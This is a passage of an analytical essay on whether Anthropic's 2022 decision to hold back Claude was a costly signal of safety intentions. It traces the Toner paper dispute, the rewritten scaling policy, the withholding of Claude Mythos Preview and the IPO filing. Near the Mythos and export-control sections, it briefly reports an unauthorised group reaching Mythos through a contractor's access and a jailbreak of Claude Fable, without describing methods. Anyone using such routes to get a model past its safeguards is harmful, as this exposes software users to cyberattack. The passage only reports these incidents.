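*Decoding Intentions* classes Claude's delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable chatbot. The paper takes this as evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off elsewhere, such as Google's fast track for approving AI products. It also credits OpenAI with a signal of its own, the long account of GPT-4's risks published with that model in March 2023, but argues that the launch of ChatGPT overshadowed it. Anthropic had explained its delay in the middle of a long document on its website, where few people noticed it.

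Claude's delay does not fit the paper's definition neatly. Anthropic had not promised anyone in 2022 that it would wait, so it would have faced no penalty for changing its mind. Its losses came from sticking to its decision. The delay can still be evidence of good intentions if those losses were large enough to deter a company without such intentions.

### Altman's objection

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to Toner that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. In an email to colleagues, he said he had reprimanded her. He thought the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner, who had written the paper as a CSET researcher, defended it as an academic study.

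Senior people at OpenAI then discussed whether Toner should leave the board. She said in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her out. The directors dismissed him on 17 November 2023, about a month after the paper appeared. The dispute over the paper was one of several grievances, and they had older complaints about his candour, including his failure to tell them about ChatGPT.

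Altman had a point about Toner's role on the board, since most companies would object if a director publicly compared them unfavourably with a competitor. But his complaint was about who made the argument and when, which doesn't bear on whether Anthropic's delay was costly or sincere.

### What did waiting cost?

Perrigo wrote in TIME that the decision had probably cost Anthropic "billions of dollars", but didn't explain how he reached that figure. If he meant lost sales, it looks too high. OpenAI forecast revenue of only $1.2 billion for 2023 and 2024 combined, and Perrigo was writing in the middle of 2024. The figure is more plausible as an estimate of lost investment. Microsoft alone committed up to $10 billion to OpenAI in January 2023, while Anthropic had raised a little over $7 billion from all its investors by the time of Perrigo's profile. Even so, Anthropic would have received that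 extra investment only if Claude had been as popular as ChatGPT, which was unlikely because Anthropic was short of servers. "Billions" is a reasonable guess at what was at stake, but nobody has shown that Anthropic lost that much.

Amodei's expectations in the summer of 2022 matter more than what happened later, because a sacrifice is weak evidence of someone's motives if they didn't know they were making it. OpenAI's own staff thought ChatGPT would have at most 100,000 users in its first week, and Amodei may have had equally modest hopes for Claude. But then he would have had little reason to fear an arms race, since other labs would hurry to copy a chatbot only if people wanted it. If he sincerely feared a race at the time, he must also have thought Claude had a good chance of making a lot of money, so holding it back was a real sacrifice.

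The loss does not seem to have lasted. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion in May, and thought Anthropic had gained an advantage over OpenAI, which investors had last valued at $852 billion. By November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public, Singh was calling it a $1.5 trillion company. Going second may have pushed Anthropic towards a good market. Singh points out that the public already had a reason to use ChatGPT, so Anthropic put Claude into software people already used for work, such as Notion. Anthropic might have been even bigger if it had launched first, and Amodei believes it gave up the lead among consumers.

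### A signal that nobody could see

The public did not know in 2022 that Claude existed, so people could not have learned anything from the delay at the time. Anthropic's employees knew, and perhaps some investors did too, but the company did not explain the delay publicly until March 2023, when it was bringing Claude to market and discussing the delay had no downside.

The secrecy makes the decision more convincing in one way, because a company that announces it is withholding a product may be doing it for the praise. Anthropic got no praise in 2022, and few people would have cared that the company had waited if Claude had never become well known. But nobody outside the company could check its reasons, and Anthropic described them only after they had begun to make it look good.

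*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a theoretical paper about how AI developers can show good intentions, discusses how hard such signals are to fake. Anthropic's delay would have been hard to fake, since the company plainly had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out and didn't release it. The motive would have been easier to fake, because a company that had waited for lack of staff or computing power could later have said it waited for safety reasons.

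Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking it equally likely that Anthropic puts safety first or puts profit first. Let *s* be the probability that a safety-first company in Anthropic's position would have held Claude back, and *m* the probability that a profit-first company would have. On learning about the delay, the outsider should believe that Anthropic puts safety first with probability:

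*P* = *s* / (*s* + *m*)

If *s* is 90% and *m* is 10%, the outsider's confidence rises from 50% to 90%. But if a profit-first company with so few engineers and servers would have held back half the time, *m* is 50% and confidence rises only to 64%.

The true value of *m* is probably somewhere in between. A shortage of staff and servers explains why Anthropic did not open Claude to everyone that summer, but it does not explain why the company did not sell access to a few businesses. A company that cared only about money would probably have done so, or at least announced what it had built to attract investors. The delay is therefore evidence that Anthropic puts safety before profit, but weaker evidence than the same delay would be from a large, well-equipped company.

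### How the story became useful

By 2024 the decision had helped Anthropic's reputation. According to Perrigo, many people in AI safety found Amodei more credible than Altman, who had given similar warnings, because they saw the delay as a sign that Anthropic cared more about safety than about money and acclaim. Anthropic's executives expected this reputation, along with their staff and algorithms, to help keep the company independent. Jack Clark described Anthropic's "essential bet" as showing that "a safer technology makes more money".

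If Clark is right, the delay may belong in another of CSET's categories. It fits well as an instalment cost only if Anthropic never recovered the money. If its reputation for caution later attracted researchers and customers, the cost was reducible, and a shrewd company with no special concern for safety might have accepted it. However, there is little direct evidence that the story of the 2022 delay persuaded anyone to take a job at Anthropic or sign a contract with it. It would also have been strange to give up a market in the hope of favourable press coverage later.

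*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* also examines how a signal's meaning changes once people have an incentive to send it. In 2022 nobody at Anthropic could have been sure that holding back a chatbot would impress people. The company has since learned that it does, so outsiders can infer a little less about its motives from each later decision to withhold a model. When Anthropic announced a model in April 2026 that it considered too dangerous to release, Fortune (2026) observed that this stance could in the long run benefit the company, which was reportedly preparing to sell shares.

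### Claude 3 and the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. This angered some people who thought the company had told them it would build models as good as anyone's to study them, but release only models no better than what rivals already offered. Claude 1 and Claude 2 had fitted that description. *What could be more topical on the EAF* treats the release of Claude 3 Opus, the largest version, as the point at which Anthropic broke with the impression its leaders had given early investors and staff.

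No public document contains such a promise. In March 2023 Anthropic said that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities and did not want to speed up progress, which is much vaguer. The critics relied mainly on private conversations. Several people remembered these similarly, so Anthropic's leaders probably did say something of the kind, but it is harder to know what they meant. One defence offered during the dispute was that listeners had mistaken a description of the company's intentions at the time for a promise.

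That defence may be right about what Anthropic said, but the company had benefited from the impression. People who worried about a race were more willing to work for the company or fund it if they believed it would not lead one. If its leaders knew that people believed this and did not correct them, they were at fault even if they had promised nothing.

Claude 3 also shows how much Anthropic had changed since 2022. It had waited to release Claude until other companies' chatbots were nearly as good, but two years later it was willing to go first. Money partly explains the change. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train and that the best models of 2024 would cost around $1 billion. The trend pointed to about $10 billion for the generation after that. A company that sold only second-best models would have struggled to raise such sums. Andrew Strait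 of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, warned in the same article that Anthropic's voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

### From a promise to pause to a process

The most important of those commitments was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its rivals continued.

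The new policy relies on published assessments called Risk Reports. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger other companies' systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve the report.

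OpenAI used a similar argument in 2022, when it judged ChatGPT acceptable because it was somewhat safer than models people could already use. Anthropic has put more checks on this reasoning than OpenAI did, since OpenAI's directors didn't know ChatGPT was about to launch. But a company that reasons this way will become less careful when its rivals do, which is the danger Anthropic said it wanted to avoid by holding Claude back.

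In 2022 Anthropic held back its chatbot without asking anyone else to do the same, but it has since made its willingness to slow down depend on others. On 4 June 2026 it published "When AI builds itself", a report by Marina Favaro and Clark, which argues that the world should keep the option of slowing AI development. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic would pause only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same.

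The title of that article sums up the critic's case, and the pattern fits. Anthropic held back when it was small, and did so less as it had more to lose. But there is also a respectable reason for the change, unrelated to profit. When several labs are about equally advanced, one lab stopping alone gains the world very little time, as the arithmetic of a four-lab race suggests. Anthropic could believe in 2022 that it was the lab most likely to start the race, but it no longer could by 2026.

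### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's defenders have better evidence from the spring of 2026. On 7 April, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that Anthropic thought a broad release would be irresponsible. It offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar.

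*Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic said at that stage that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a wide release. Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group got into the model despite the restrictions on the day of the announcement, by using a contractor's access to an outside company's systems.

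Amodei later said that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger protections against misuse for hacking. The delay was about as long as the one in 2022, but Anthropic gave a different reason for it and handled it differently.

| | Claude, 2022 | Mythos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason given | A release might start a race | Criminals or hostile states might use the model for cyberattacks |
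| What the public knew | Nothing in 2022, and no explanation of the delay until March 2023 | That the model existed, and why it was unavailable |
| Outside users during the wait | Paid testers, then a few companies from late 2022 | About 50 partners working on cyber defence |
| What ended the wait | Another lab's launch | Stronger safeguards |

Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos is much easier to check than its reason for withholding Claude. Outsiders could count the vulnerabilities and test the safeguards, whereas nobody can observe the race that a release of Claude might have started. Anthropic also announced the Mythos decision while it was still giving up the benefits of a release, which made the decision a costly signal in a way that withholding Claude was not. People would have noticed if Anthropic had released Mythos in May without better safeguards.

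However, Anthropic's fears in 2022 would have been a reason not to make that announcement. The company kept quiet about Claude then because rivals might hurry if they learned what was possible. In 2026 it published 244 pages that showed them this. Evidently it either no longer believed that keeping its progress secret could prevent a race, or thought that warning people about cyberattacks was more important.

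It is uncertain how much the Mythos delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei said the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead. But Fortune put Anthropic's value at about $380 billion in April, and Singh put it at $1.5 trillion seven months later, so investors do not seem to have penalized it for the delay.

On 12 June the White House used export controls to shut down Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz reports in his AI newsletter, *AI #173*, that the administration blamed a jailbreak of Fable that Amazon had told it about. Officials complained that when they called Amodei, he explained why he saw no need to withdraw the model instead of withdrawing it. Amodei may have been right about the danger, and Mowshowitz puts the word "jailbreak" in inverted commas. But this time Anthropic wanted to keep a model available when the government wanted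 it held back.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from the same month, argues that it is wrong to call Anthropic hypocritical, because the company had suffered real consequences that spring for one of its safety positions. The essay considers it more useful to ask who will have the authority to slow or stop the next model now that Anthropic is becoming a public company, and whether anyone outside would notice if they used it.

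### "Race to the top"

In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's whole strategy in an argument on X with Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that the argument grew out of a backlash against Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill. On 19 October Calvin wrote that the company's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Two days later, Amodei thanked him, conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the points better, and listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company money but made AI safer. These included delaying Mythos, refusing to do business with firms under Chinese state control, and adopting strict protections against biological weapons, which competitors used as a selling point against Anthropic.

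He said Anthropic's strategy had "always" been a "race to the top", in which it raises the industry's standard by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. This works only if Anthropic is at the frontier, because other companies are unlikely to copy a lab that has fallen behind.

The idea that influence comes from leading is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic did in 2022. By that reasoning, it should have released Claude first and set a careful example for OpenAI and Google. Instead, it held Claude back, even though the chatbot was probably as good as any.

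Amodei could answer that the first popular chatbot was a special case because, however carefully it was launched, it would show rivals that millions of people wanted one. Once ChatGPT had shown this, Anthropic had nothing left to protect by waiting and could start competing on safety. Anthropic also had few safety practices for rivals to copy in 2022, since its scaling policy was still a year away. On this view, Anthropic turned to a "race to the top" after its first plan had failed, and "always" is an exaggeration.

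The argument is also weak evidence of motive, because a company that wants to make AI safe by leading the industry will try to build the best models and sell a lot of them, and so will a company that wants to make money. Outsiders can tell the two apart only when safety and profit call for different decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) described such a case in September. Three unnamed sources said that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, shortly after Amodei had called on the whole industry to release new capabilities more slowly. He could say that he had asked everyone to slow down together and had never offered to do it alone. But Anthropic did wait alone in 2022, so that decision is still better evidence of its motives than most of what it has done since.

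### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its plans to sell shares. Introducing a profile that opens with the 2022 delay, Singh writes that the founders have told investors there is "one decision they're prepared to make all over again". The decision is apparently to hold back a model.

The prospectus is more guarded than that. According to Sharma's summary, a team first looks for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay a release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also put off training a new model for over a month while it improved its defences against theft. The company also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with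 competitors and reduce its revenue growth.

These warnings have some value as evidence, because a company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. But they also make it harder for investors to complain when a launch slips, and a warning that Anthropic may withhold a model does not oblige it to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as normal as possible. He also read the filing as ruling out any slowdown that the rest of the industry did not join.

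Anthropic's legal structure gives it room to delay a launch. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't easily force or prevent a launch. Sharma notes that outside shareholders suing to enforce the trust's terms must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case.

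Delaying a release is a much larger decision for Anthropic now than when it was a start-up with no product. It had revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months, according to EconoTimes, or about $3.7 billion a month. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it could afford a delay but would still have enormous bills to pay. Sharma suggests that the board of any AI company should estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Amodei had held Claude back for about that long when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but Anthropic had no customers then.
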